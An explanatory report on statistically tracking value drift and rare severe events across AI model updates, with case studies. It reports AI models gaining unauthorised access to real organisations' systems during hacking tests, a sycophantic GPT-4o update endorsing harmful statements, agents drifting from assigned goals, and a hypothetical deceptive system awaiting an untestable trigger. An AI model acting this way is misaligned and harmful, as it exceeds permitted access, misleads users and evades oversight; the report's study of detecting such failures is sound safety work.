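A slow decline is hard to see from one version to the next. Detecting a single step from 4% to 4.1% takes about 610,000 episodes per version. After 20 such updates, or about four days at Cursor's pace, the rate has reached 6%, and comparing 1,860 episodes from the current version with 1,860 from the baseline will probably reveal the increase. Testing against the previous version is still worthwhile, because a sudden jump between consecutive versions shows which update to undo.

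A fixed baseline can also mislead if the system improves before it gets worse. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues compared every model with its own performance after the first cycle. The largest model's score on the Vietnamese test first improved by more than 1.5%, because practice on other languages helped, and then worsened. A model that has gained 1.5% and then lost 1% still looks better than its baseline. The operator should therefore plot the whole series and compare the current version with both the first version and the best so far.

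### Drift that researchers have measured

Shao and colleagues, whose coding agent lost almost half its refusals after three rounds of tasks, also followed two other systems over time. In one experiment, models from the Qwen2.5 family set themselves coding problems, solved them and trained on the results for 200 steps. Every 10 steps, the researchers tested the models on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, and recorded the share of safe responses. That share fell gradually. The researchers note that such a decline can happen even when the problems a model sets itself contain nothing openly harmful.

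The other system was a simulation of the customer-service agent whose memory links refunds with good ratings. It dealt with customers for 100 rounds and answered 10 test queries every 10 rounds. Its behaviour seemed stable until round 60, when it suddenly became much less safe. In the logs, the change followed one unreasonable refund that had earned a high rating.

Ten queries are enough to see a collapse but not a gradual decline. Reliably detecting a rise in unsafe answers from 10% to 30% takes about 60 queries at each point, so the agent may have been getting worse before round 60. The logs are better evidence of a sudden change than the curve is.

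Neither the self-trained models nor the memory agents were easy to repair. Extra safety training raised one self-trained model's share of safe responses from 59.5% to only 62.75%, still below its level before self-training. Telling the coding agent to treat its memories as references, not rules, raised its refusal rate from 54.4% to 66.9%, far short of the original 99.4%. These interventions were fairly light, but the results suggest that an operator who relies on being able to correct errors should keep old versions and be ready to restore one.

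*Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025) studied a narrower kind of drift, in which an agent departs from its instructions during one long run. The agent managed a simulated stock portfolio and was told either to maximise profits or to minimise carbon emissions, while emails and news articles pushed it towards the other goal. The drift score was the fraction of the budget that the agent invested in line with its goal in a baseline run without this pressure, minus the fraction under pressure. If the fractions were 80% and 60%, the score was 0.2.

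The study tested four models and averaged each result over 20 random seeds. When the goal was stated plainly, scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for agents told to maximise profits and from 0.25 to 0.37 for those told to minimise emissions. A more emphatic instruction reduced drift considerably. The best agent, built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens in the hardest setting.

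An operator who borrows this score should keep the sign of each difference when averaging over the seeds. Arike and colleagues counted any movement towards the assigned goal as zero before averaging, because they were interested only in movement away from it. With that method, an agent whose choices simply varied from run to run would get a positive drift score, since only the bad runs would count.

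In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on newer models, using 10 seeds. All except the older GPT-4o-mini showed practically no drift over 30 steps under pressure. The researchers then gave the other models GPT-4o-mini's history after it had drifted for 30 steps and had them take over. Qwen3-235B and the standard Gemini 2.5 Flash continued to drift. Some others seemed to recognise the correct goal but didn't pursue it effectively. Only GPT-5.1 was consistently resilient across versions of the experiment.

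These results involved no update or lasting memory, so they are not evidence of value drift between versions. But a newly updated agent may well inherit its predecessor's notes and half-finished tasks. If the operator tests it with an empty memory, it may pass and then pick up its predecessor's habits once deployed. The test should include whatever the agent will inherit.

The earlier score accumulated over the run, but Menon and colleagues also scored the portfolio at each step. If an agent with a steady budget behaves perfectly for 20 steps and then abandons its goal for 10, its cumulative score is about 0.33 and its current score is 1. For the same reason, an operator should average over recent episodes from the current version rather than everything the system has done since release.

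Tracking average scores assumes that the grade measures the behaviour that might drift. In another of Shao and colleagues' experiments, an automated search spent 20 rounds rearranging the steps of a coding agent's workflow to improve its performance on programming problems. The agent's refusal rate for harmful code requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%. An operator tracking only programming scores would not have seen this drop.

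### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Something similar happened with ChatGPT, which 500 million people were using each week. On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and finished the next day. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) admits that the new version was noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. Georgetown Law's *AI Sycophancy & OpenAI* says it endorsed harmful and delusional statements.

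By Sunday 27 April, staff could see that something was wrong. They changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

Before the release, average results on OpenAI's own test sets had been generally positive. The company had also run an A/B test, comparing the reactions of a small group given the new version with those of other users, and people seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no sycophancy test in its release process and decided to trust the users' reactions.

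Those reactions were also part of the cause, because the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, together weakened the main reward signal that had been keeping sycophancy in check. The company's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback.

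Grading answers for flattery and averaging the grades might well have caught the problem. For instance, if the share of flattering answers had risen from 10% to 15%, about 680 graded answers from each version would have given an 80% chance of detecting the increase. A larger A/B test would probably not have helped, since it would only have measured users' approval more precisely.

OpenAI could correct the model because it had kept the previous version and could return to it within days. But some people who acted on the model's advice in the meantime may have suffered harm that can't be reversed, so dangerous encouragement needs its own entry on the operator's list. OpenAI has since said it will add sycophancy tests to its release process and block a launch over behaviour problems even when A/B tests look good.

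## Why weighting the average by severity does not solve the high-stakes case

In the comparison of versions A and B, the mean score hid a deletion by counting it as one fault, the same as a misfiled note. The obvious remedy is to weight each fault by the harm it does. Expected harm is itself an average, so an operator who tracks the weighted score would seem to need no separate number for severe events.

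Many engineers already think of risk this way. TU Delft's textbook chapter *Definition of Risk* multiplies the probability of an event by its damage, which gives a figure such as euros per year. According to the European Commission's *Article 3* page, the EU's AI Act also defines risk as a combination of the probability and severity of harm, though it doesn't call for multiplying them.

Suppose 3% of an assistant's episodes contain a minor fault with a severity of 1, and one episode in a million contains a severe event with a severity of a million. Per episode, minor faults add 0.03 to expected harm and severe events add 1, so severe events make up 97% of the total. That share seems right for a safety measure, but the weighted average is a good measure for tracking drift only if a sample can estimate it, later gains can make up for a loss, and somebody knows how much harm a severe event does.

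### Most samples miss the event

The chance that 10,000 episodes contain no severe event is (1 − 10^-6)^10,000, or 99%. In those samples the weighted mean is about 0.03, while the true value is 1.03. Nearly all the other samples contain one event, which adds 10^6/10,000 = 100, so the estimate is about a hundred times too high. These errors cancel out over many samples, but an operator usually has only one, and no sample of this size can give an estimate close to the true value.

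Collecting more data improves the estimates only slowly. It takes about 3,200 episodes to estimate the rate of minor faults with a standard error of 10% of that rate, and about 100 million to estimate the rate of the severe event with the same relative precision.

Suppose an update cuts minor faults from 3% to 2% but makes the severe event ten times as likely. Expected harm rises from 1.03 to 10.02. But if the operator samples 10,000 episodes from each version, there is a 90% chance that neither sample contains a severe event. In that case, the weighted mean will appear to improve from 0.03 to 0.02, because the weight on severe events has no effect when the samples contain none. The Alignment Research Center sees a similar problem in training, where maximising average performance can fail to control the probability of rare, harmful events.

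Weighting by severity adds no information about drift even if the operator estimates the probability of the severe event in some other way and then multiplies it by the severity. This is a sound way to calculate expected harm, and it can help the operator decide whether an extra review step is worthwhile. But the severity is the same every time, so the operator is tracking only the probability.

### When one event ends the process

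If a severe event would end the operation, no good behaviour could follow to offset it. Even a perfect estimate of expected harm would then leave out the chance that the operation survives. If the event has probability p in each episode, the chance of getting through N episodes without it is (1 − p)^N. When p is one in a million, the chance of surviving a million episodes is about 37%. Doubling p lowers that to about 14%.

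Suppose two systems each earn 2 per episode. One causes a loss of 1 every time, and the other has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a loss of a million, so both have the same expected harm and make an average profit of 1. But a business that uses the second system and has savings of 100,000 can't pay for the large loss until it has earned another 900,000, which takes 450,000 episodes. There is a 36% chance that the loss comes first.

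Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, objected to defining risk as "probability times consequence" because the product makes a rare disaster look equal to a frequent nuisance, which they considered "clearly not the same thing at all". Haimes (1992), in *Risk of Extreme Events and the Fallacy of the Expected Value*, added that managers are mostly concerned with the particular case in front of them, not with the average outcome of all similar cases. A customer who loses everything can't plan around the average the way an insurer with a million customers can.

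The severity weight for an event can include the lost future. This is sound in theory, and Christiano's U_t already takes the future into account, but it makes the weight much harder to estimate. And if people would not accept the event in exchange for any benefit, no finite weight is high enough. With an infinite weight, every version that has any chance of causing the event has infinite expected harm, so a version that fails once in a thousand episodes gets the same score as one that fails once in a billion.

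The survival formula also explains how a dangerous system can pass its tests. The Alignment Research Center points out that an AI system typically spends more time in use than in training, so it could have a constant probability of catastrophe that is too low to show up in training but high enough to make one likely eventually. If that probability is one in a million per episode, the system has a 99% chance of getting through a 10,000-episode test without a catastrophe and a 0.005% chance of getting through ten million episodes of use.

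### The cost is a guess

An operator can measure the harm from a misfiled note by timing how long a clerk takes to refile it, but has no comparable way to measure the harm from leaking a hospital's patient records. If the leak's true severity is 100,000 or ten million instead of a million, it adds 0.1 or 10 to expected harm instead of 1. Either error is much larger than the 0.03 that all the minor faults add.

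The choice of severity weight can also determine which version scores better. Version B avoided 200 minor faults but deleted one customer's data, so it scores better if we count a deletion as less than 200 times as bad as a misfiled note, and worse if we count it as more. Two reasonable people could therefore look at the same 20,000 episodes and disagree about which way the system had drifted.

Some kinds of harm, such as loss of life and loss of property, have no common unit. Kaplan and Garrick suggest treating them as separate dimensions. Their table for a shipment of spent nuclear fuel, for example, gives the probability that at least a given number of people receive at least a given dose of radiation. People can use the table without deciding how many small doses are as bad as one large dose.

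Automatic grading can introduce another problem by limiting how much a severe answer counts. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, an AI judge scores each answer from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25. If an operator simply averaged these scores, the most harmful answer possible would count only as much as four of the mildest bad ones. The paper avoids this by treating every answer that scores at least 0.75 as harmful and estimating how often such answers occur.

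### Averaging only the worst episodes

Another remedy is to leave out ordinary episodes and average only the worst ones. Haimes recommended a measure of this kind for extreme events. Banks call a common version expected shortfall, and machine-learning researchers usually call it conditional value at risk, or CVaR. The calculation has two steps:

1. Find the value at risk, which is the smallest loss that at least 99% of episodes do not exceed.
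2. Average the losses in the worst 1% of episodes.

*Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) describes how developers can train a model on conditional value at risk (CVaR). They raise the average reward for the worst responses instead of the average for all responses.

In the example, severe events make up one millionth of all episodes, and minor faults that cost 1 fill the rest of the worst 1%. The true CVaR is therefore

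(10^-6 × 10^6 + 0.009999 × 1) / 0.01 ≈ 101

The average should cover exactly the worst 1% of episodes. Including every episode with a loss at or above the value at risk would bring in all the minor faults, because each has a loss of 1, which equals the value at risk. The average would then be about 34.

CVaR here is the average severity of the worst 1% of episodes, which is 100 episodes in a sample of 10,000. There is a 99% chance that all 100 are minor faults, and in that case the estimate is 1. If one is a severe event, the estimate is about 10,000. CVaR gives a severe event more weight than the ordinary mean does, but only if the event appears in the sample.

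CVaR works better when bad episodes are common enough to fill the tail. *SHARP* (Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson, 2026) tested 11 language models on 901 prompts about socially sensitive subjects. Three AI judges graded the answers for bias, unfairness, ethical problems and unreliability, and the researchers combined the grades into a risk score. Their main measure was the average score on the worst 5% of prompts (about 45). Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a slightly better mean than Gemini 1.5 Pro (0.449 against 0.463, where lower is better) but a worse tail average (3.78 against 3.50).

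Only this pair of models changed order, and the other nine have the same rank on both measures, so the tail average added little to the ranking. Abhishek and colleagues also report that models with similar average risk can differ more than twofold in the tail, but their table contains such a pair only if means of 0.16 and 0.45 count as similar. The choice of prompt explained 26% of the variation in scores and the choice of model explained 14%, which is another reason to give both versions the same tasks. The researchers stress that their scores are not real-world rates of harm.

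Banks have more experience with tail averages. After the financial crisis, international regulators replaced value at risk in banks' internal models with expected shortfall, which averages the losses in the tail, according to the Bank for International Settlements' summary *Revised market risk framework*. Yamai and Yoshiba (2005), in *Value-at-risk versus expected shortfall*, explain that value at risk ignores the size of losses beyond it, but they also found that expected shortfall needs a larger sample to be equally accurate. Danielsson and Zhou (2017), in *Why risk is so hard to measure*, also found expected shortfall less accurate than value at risk, and concluded that risk forecasts from small samples are extremely uncertain.

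Expected shortfall is also harder to check against later outcomes. Carver, in *Back-testing expected shortfall*, reported that regulators thought it was enough to keep testing value at risk, which leaves out the tail losses that had motivated the move to expected shortfall.

An AI operator has a harder problem than a bank in one respect. Moderate trading losses are some evidence about large ones, because both come from movements in the same prices. Even so, Yamai and Yoshiba found in *Comparative analyses of expected shortfall and value-at-risk under market stress* that both measures can underestimate risk when large losses are unusually likely. Misfiled notes are much weaker evidence about deleted databases, because the two may have entirely different causes.

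### Percentiles and the chance of at least one event

The table compares several measures before and after the severe event becomes ten times as likely. Minor faults stay at 3% throughout.

| Measure | True value at 1 in 1,000,000 | True value at 1 in 100,000 | Usual result from 10,000 episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity-weighted mean | 1.03 | 10.03 | 0.03 |
| CVaR (worst 1%) | 101 | 1,001 | 1 |
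| 99th percentile of cost | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Chance of at least one event in a million episodes | 63% | 99.995% | No direct estimate |
| Cost of the worst possible episode | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 1 |

The 99th percentile is the value at risk from the first step above. It is easy to estimate but useless for this purpose. It would stay at 1 until severe events happened in more than 1% of episodes, a ten-thousandfold increase. Percentiles work better for quantities that vary in ordinary use, such as the size of a refund or the number of files an agent changes. If the 99th percentile of refunds rises from $80 to $400, the operator has good reason to investigate, and a few thousand episodes are enough to detect the change.

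If each episode has a probability p of a severe event, the chance of at least one in N episodes is 1 − (1 − p)^N. Operators can use this to decide whether to run a system for a given period and to set a limit in advance. For example, an operator who wants at most a 1% chance of a severe event in a million episodes needs p to be no more than about one in 100 million.

People sometimes confuse the chance of at least one event with the expected number of events, Np. A footnote in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* treats the two as approximately equal for a million queries, each with a one-in-a-million chance of an event. The expected number is 1, but the chance of at least one event is 63%. The two are close only when Np is small.

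The chance of at least one event has two drawbacks as a measure of drift. It rises when more people use the system, even if the system hasn't changed, and it barely moves once it is close to 100%. The formula also assumes that episodes are independent. If a single bad memory can cause fifty failures in a week, the same average number of events will come in fewer, larger clusters.

### Why the worst case hardly moves

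Tracking only the worst case instead of the average would not detect drift if the worst case means the worst text a model could possibly produce. A language model normally gives every possible token some probability, so if it samples without restrictions, every version could in principle produce any text and therefore has the same worst case.

An operator can measure only the worst behaviour found so far, which depends on how thoroughly the operator searched. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* tested five safety-trained models on 313 harmful requests, without any tricks to get round their safeguards. For each request, the researchers first took one answer by choosing the most likely token at each step, then sampled 10,000 answers at random.

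| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, one attempt | Requests with at least one, 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

A test that checked only whether a model could ever give a harmful answer would fail all five models, although they clearly differ. Counting the requests on which a model ever fails separates them, but the result depends on the number of attempts. Llama-3.1-8B failed on fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B at first, but on more after 1,000 attempts per request. If an operator made more attempts per request each month, the count would rise even if the model stayed the same.

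### Christiano's case for worst-case guarantees

A worst-case guarantee is still a sensible goal for training. Christiano argued in 2018 that good average performance on the training inputs is not enough for powerful systems, because they could quickly cause irreversible damage. Developers need to ensure that such a system does not have even a small chance of failing too badly, including on new kinds of input.

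A guarantee that a system behaves acceptably on every possible input holds however people end up using the system, while a measured rate applies only to the inputs that the operator sampled. The Alignment Research Center describes a deceptive system that waits for an input its testers cannot produce, such as the solution to a cryptographic puzzle that it expects someone to solve later. Such a system could have a severe-event rate of zero today and still be extremely dangerous.

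Christiano distinguished benign failures, in which a system handles an unfamiliar situation badly, from malign ones, in which it competently pursues a goal that nobody intended. He thought eliminating every benign failure was neither necessary nor possible, but he had some hope of eliminating malign ones.

Christiano discussed three approaches. Developers could search for inputs that cause catastrophic failures and train the system on them, but the search might take twice as long for each new failure, and some that the developers missed will always come up in use. They could try to prove mathematically that no bad input exists, but they would first need to define precisely what counts as bad. Or they could examine the model's internal workings for signs that it would behave differently under other conditions. Christiano considered all three very difficult but saw no decisive reason why they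 must fail.

He also warned against simply training away a catastrophic failure that developers find by looking inside a model, because repeated rounds might remove only the failures they can understand. He thought developers who are at all unsure of their methods should treat the discovery as a near miss and seriously rework the project. This seems right for operators too. An operator who finds one reproducible way to make an agent destroy customers' data has a reason to act, even if the severe-event rate has not changed.

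### A rate under stated conditions

To track drift, the operator needs a number that changes when severe behaviour becomes more or less likely, such as the severe-event rate. In the example above, this rate rises from one in a million to one in 100,000, so severe events have become ten times as likely. The operator can measure this without assigning a weight to each event, and only has to decide which events are severe enough to count.

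The rate depends on the conditions the system runs under as well as the system itself. The operator should therefore keep the source of the episodes, the system's tools and permissions, and its sampling settings the same for both versions, and record them alongside each figure.

Catastrophic failures under deliberate attack can also be measured as a rate. The Alignment Research Center suggests treating a red team, a group that tries to make a system misbehave, as a process that generates inputs, and asking how likely one of those inputs is to cause a catastrophe. If each version faces the same attack method and the same number of attempts, the operator can compare this rate across versions over time. The operator should keep it separate from the rate in ordinary use.

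One threshold may be too crude when severe events differ greatly in size. Instead of a single expected value, Kaplan and Garrick use a curve that gives the probability of damage at or above each level. An operator could approximate this curve by tracking how often losses exceed $1,000, $100,000 and $10 million. Kaplan and Garrick would also add a category for scenarios that nobody has thought of, and reviewers can do the same by flagging any serious harm, even if it is not on the operator's list.

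None of this makes rare events easier to find. But a report of "0 severe events in 10,000 episodes" makes it clear that the operator knows little about events rarer than 1 in 10,000. A weighted mean of 0.03 looks like a precise measurement of expected harm, even though it is too low by a factor of more than 30.

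## Counting severe events

An operator who finds no severe events in 10,000 episodes can be fairly confident that they happen in fewer than 3 episodes in 10,000. This holds only if the episodes come from ordinary use and the checks would have caught any event that happened. A sound count takes six steps, in this order:

1. Define the severe event before looking at any episodes.
2. Set the highest rate that would be tolerable.
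3. Sample episodes from ordinary use and count the events.
4. Turn the count into an upper limit on the rate.
5. Correct that limit for events that the checks miss.
6. After each update, decide how much of the old evidence still applies.

### Defining the event

The definition of a severe event comes before the review of episodes, because people who have already seen the episodes can word the definition to include or exclude particular ones. For example, an operator counting irreversible deletions of customer data has to decide whether a deletion counts if the hosting company restores the data days later, as Railway did for PocketOS. An operator who has just had such a deletion has a strong motive to decide that it doesn't.

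Defining an event by what the system did is also safer than defining it by what the system believed. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported in July that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations during tests of their hacking skills. The prompts said that the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Anthropic at first considered this closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models seemed to believe that their targets were part of the exercise. Six weeks later, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) conceded that the company should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based on what the models wrote, and attributed the behaviour to biased reasoning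 and recklessness. A definition that required the model to know its target was real could have excluded an incident in July and included it in September, whereas "unauthorised access to a system outside the test" would have included it both times.

The operator also has to decide whether to count incidents or runs. Anthropic's three incidents took place in six runs, four of which attacked the same company. The severe-event rate is a probability per episode, so the right count is six. But those four attacks all happened because the fictional target shared its name with a real company's website, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than to four. Anyone who treats them as independent will be too confident about the rate. It is best to record both the number of incidents and the number of runs.

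### Setting a tolerable rate

If p is the rate of severe events per episode, the chance of at least one in N episodes is 1 − (1 − p)^N. To keep that chance below a small limit α, p must be below about α/N. With α = 1% and N = 100 million, the tolerable rate is about 1 in 10 billion episodes. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) starts from the same formula for the software that flies aircraft.

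N should cover the whole period the operator cares about, not just the life of one version. If the operator released a new version every week and allowed each one a 1% chance of a severe event, the chance of at least one severe event in a year would be about 41%.

The most often quoted requirement for airliners is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion flying hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, note that at this rate a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of such a failure in 30 years. In the notation used here, α is 10% and N is about 100 million hours. They also describe the British nuclear industry's very different approach. Its guidelines at the time did not let anyone assume that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands, so a plant that needed a lower rate had to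 get it from separate safety mechanisms.

### From a count to an upper limit

Suppose the operator checks n episodes and finds no severe events. If the true rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^n, which is very close to e^(−np) when p is small. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

e^(−np) = 0.05, so np = −ln 0.05 ≈ 3.0, and p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. At 99% confidence the limit is about 4.6/n. If the operator does find events, a similar calculation gives a higher limit.

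| Severe events in n episodes | 95% upper limit on the rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n |
| 1 | 4.7/n |
| 2 | 6.3/n |
| 3 | 7.8/n |
| 4 | 9.2/n |

For the assistant that manages customer records, version A had no deletions in 10,000 episodes and version B had one. The upper limits on their deletion rates are 3.0 and 4.7 per 10,000 episodes, which hardly differ.

To show that a rate is below 1 in 10 billion, the operator needs 3 × 10^10 clean episodes, which is 300 times the 100 million it plans to run. The ratio is 3/α for any N, so an operator who wants at most a 1% chance of an event has to test 300 times as many episodes as it plans to run.

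A good version may also fail this test. Butler and Finelli distinguish the risk of accepting a bad system from the risk of rejecting a good one, and a short test that tolerates no failures has a high risk of rejecting a good one. A version that only just meets the target has a 5% chance of completing 3 × 10^10 episodes without an event. To have a 95% chance, its true rate would have to be about one-sixtieth of the target.

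Butler and Finelli calculated how long such tests would take for a flight system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. The expected wait for the first failure is 1.14 million years with one copy of the system and 114 years with 10,000 copies running side by side. They thought cost would rarely allow more than ten copies.

AI operators can collect episodes quickly because copies of a model are cheap. A company that handles a billion episodes a day reaches 3 × 10^10 in a month. But Butler and Finelli point out that someone has to check whether each answer was right, which often takes longer than running the program. At one cent per transcript, checking 3 × 10^10 transcripts would cost $300 million, so most operators with a target as low as 1 in 10^10 will have to forecast the rate instead of counting. For a target of 1 in 10,000, 30,000 episodes without a severe event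 are enough, and many operators could check that many for each important version.

### Comparing two versions

To find out whether the rate has changed, the operator can use the same sample-size formula as for average scores. Suppose the baseline version has a rate of 1 in 100,000 and the operator wants an 80% chance of detecting a doubling, with a 5% risk of a false alarm:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (10^-5 + 2 × 10^-5) / (10^-5)² ≈ 2.35 million episodes per version

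The number needed is inversely proportional to the baseline rate. It is about 23,500 per version for a baseline rate of 1 in 1,000, and 235 million for a rate of 1 in 10 million. In each case the operator would expect about 24 events from the baseline version and 47 from the new one.

The formula is unreliable when there are only a few events, but a simpler check works if both samples are the same size. If the versions have the same rate, each event is equally likely to come from either of them. The chance that five events all come from the new version is then 1 in 32, so if they do, that is reasonable evidence that it has got worse. With a single deletion, the chance is 1 in 2.

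Nobody should let 70 severe events happen in order to measure a doubling, so for such comparisons the operator has to run the episodes on copies of the customers' records or count attempts that a permission check blocked.

### What an update does to the evidence

A clean record is weaker evidence of future reliability than people tend to think, even for a system that never changes. Littlewood and Strigini show that if a program has run for some period without failing, and an observer knows nothing else about it, it has only an even chance of running that long again without failing.

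A clean record is weaker evidence after an update, because it belongs to the old version. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a bug fix may introduce a new fault, and that there is no limit to how much harm a bad fix could do. The only way they see to gain confidence in the repaired program is to run it for a long time without a failure caused by the fix. Some large systems eventually reached a point where another fix was as likely to reduce their reliability as to improve it.

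Suppose an operator has released 100 versions, each of which handled a million episodes without a severe event. Pooling the 100 million episodes gives an upper limit of 3 in 100 million on the average rate of severe events across the versions. The limit for the latest version alone is 3 in a million, a hundred times higher, because only its own million episodes are direct evidence of its rate.

Even a perfect record of past updates gives an operator limited assurance about the next one. Littlewood and Strigini give the expected chance that the next attempt will succeed as (n + 1)/(n + 2), if all n attempts so far have succeeded and nothing else is known. After 100 good updates that is 101/102, which leaves about a 1% chance that the next one is bad. At Cursor's pace of one update every five hours, a 1% chance each time would mean a bad update roughly every three weeks. The formula also assumes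 the operator knows that all 100 earlier updates were good. If the tolerable rate is 1 in 10 billion, a million clean episodes per update cannot establish that.

Engineers can also extrapolate from a trend by fixing each fault they find, fitting a curve to the falling failure rate and projecting it forward. Butler and Finelli tried this on published data from six programs. In one, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. The curve implied that programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the reliability that aircraft need, and that finding the last one would take about 340,000 years of testing. The method also assumes that each change is a repair. An update that trains an AI model on users' reactions isn't a repair, so there is no reason to expect the model's severe-event rate to keep falling.

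Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, ask how much of the evidence about an old system an assessor can still use for its replacement. The assessor states a confidence that the new system fails no more often than the old one, and the method assumes the worst case consistent with that confidence. If the old system fails once in 1,000 demands and the assessor is 90% confident, the new system's expected failure probability is 1 − 0.9 × 0.999, or about 10%, because the method allows a 10% chance that the new system fails every time.

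Clean tests quickly improve this figure. In one example, the assessor is 99% sure that the old system fails at most once in 1,000 demands and 90% sure that the new one is no worse. The expected failure probability starts at 11%, drops to 0.5% after ten clean tests and reaches 0.104% after 1,000. But it never goes below 0.1%, however many tests the new system passes, because the assessor's stated beliefs are consistent with both systems failing exactly once in 1,000 demands. The old record is therefore much more useful for showing that a new version is about as safe as its predecessor than for showing that either is very safe.

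Even certainty that the new system is no worse than the old one reduces testing by less than an assessor might hope. In another example from the paper, an assessor who is certain of this needs 100,000 failure-free runs to support a failure rate of 2.63 in 100,000, compared with about 175,000 under the ordinary formula, which ignores the old system. If the assessor is only 90% confident, the pessimistic method can require more runs than the ordinary formula. The comparison is rough because the pessimistic method gives an expected failure rate, while the ordinary formula gives a 99% upper limit.

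Littlewood and colleagues prove that it is too optimistic to start from one's beliefs about the old system and update them on the new system's tests, even for someone who is certain that the new system is at least as good. The change may have turned a terrible system into a mediocre one. A terrible system would soon fail its tests, but a mediocre one can pass many of them, so a clean result is weaker evidence than it would have been for the old system.

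For an operator tracking value drift, the hard part is justifying c. An engineer can inspect a one-line code change and argue that it makes nothing worse, but nobody can read a weight update that way. The operator also can't assume that the system is no worse, because that is what they are trying to find out. I expect few operators could defend a figure as high as 90% without testing the new version.

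Evidence about the parts of a system that don't change is easier to keep. Littlewood and Strigini recommend putting safety functions in separate, simple subsystems. If a fixed program outside the model holds every deletion for 24 hours, the program's track record still counts as evidence however many times the model is updated.

### Anthropic's search for incidents

Anthropic is one of the few companies to have published both a count of severe events and the number of transcripts it searched. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two days later, Anthropic began reviewing its own cybersecurity tests. It found three incidents among 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. The two affected organisations it managed to contact had not noticed anything.

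In August, Anthropic was gathering transcripts for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, when it found a set of runs with internet access that the July search had left out. These runs contained a fourth incident, from January. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and many tests unrelated to hacking. An automated scan picked out 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. This search found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

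| Count | Divided by | Apparent rate |
|---|---|---|
| 6 runs | 141,006 runs in the July search | 1 in 23,500 |
| 3 incidents | 141,006 runs in the July search | 1 in 47,000 |
| 4 incidents | 9.2 million transcripts that Claude reviewed | 1 in 2.3 million |
| 4 incidents | 481 million transcripts in the wider search | 1 in 120 million |

Between July and September the apparent rate of incidents fell about 2,600-fold, even though the number of incidents rose. The rate fell because a wider search mostly added transcripts with no sign of internet access, in which an incident of this kind could hardly have happened. The models had not become any safer. The wider search was a sensible way to look for more incidents, but adding irrelevant episodes lowers the rate even if the models' behaviour stays the same.

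Neither figure measures how often Claude does such things in ordinary use. The models had instructions to attack a target, and the tests ran on a misconfigured network without the safeguards that Anthropic ships with its products. Anthropic thinks the behaviour is unlikely when nobody has asked for a cyberattack. The four incidents also involved four different models, so the total is not a rate for any one version.

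The rate of severe events in ordinary use is how often dangerous conditions arise multiplied by how likely the model is to cause a severe event when they do. Anthropic estimated something like that likelihood by building a simulated version of the faulty test. Claude Mythos 5, the model in the most worrying incident, took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs. The newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so in 31% and 33% of runs. But Anthropic does not know how often such conditions arise in deployment. If they arose once in ten million episodes, a likelihood of 33% would mean about 3 severe events per 100 million episodes, and if they arose once in 10,000, the rate would be a thousand times higher.

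The simulation is more useful for comparing versions, since all of them faced the same scenario. The drop from 82% to 33% is far too large to be chance, but the gap between 31% and 33% is too small to distinguish from chance at this sample size. The newer models might behave differently on real systems, because an automated auditor was trying to provoke bad behaviour, and whenever these models acted harmfully they had correctly stated that the environment was simulated.

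### Events that the checks miss

Gregory Allen, a former US defence official, said in Gallagher, Manson and Robertson's *Anthropic, OpenAI cyber failures raise concerns over US national security* that Anthropic found the hacks "because they started looking for them". Until then, the company had generally run automated reviews on only a sample of its evaluation transcripts, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Sampling is fine for estimating how often a common fault occurs, but reviewing 1% of transcripts would have had only about a 7% chance of including any of the seven runs in the four incidents.

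Detection recall is the share of severe events that the checks find. If the true rate is p and recall is r, the operator finds events at a rate of rp, so it should divide both the estimated rate and the upper limit by r. If the checks find no events in n episodes, the corrected limit is 3/(rn). With a recall of 50%, the operator needs twice as many episodes to support the same claim as with perfect recall.

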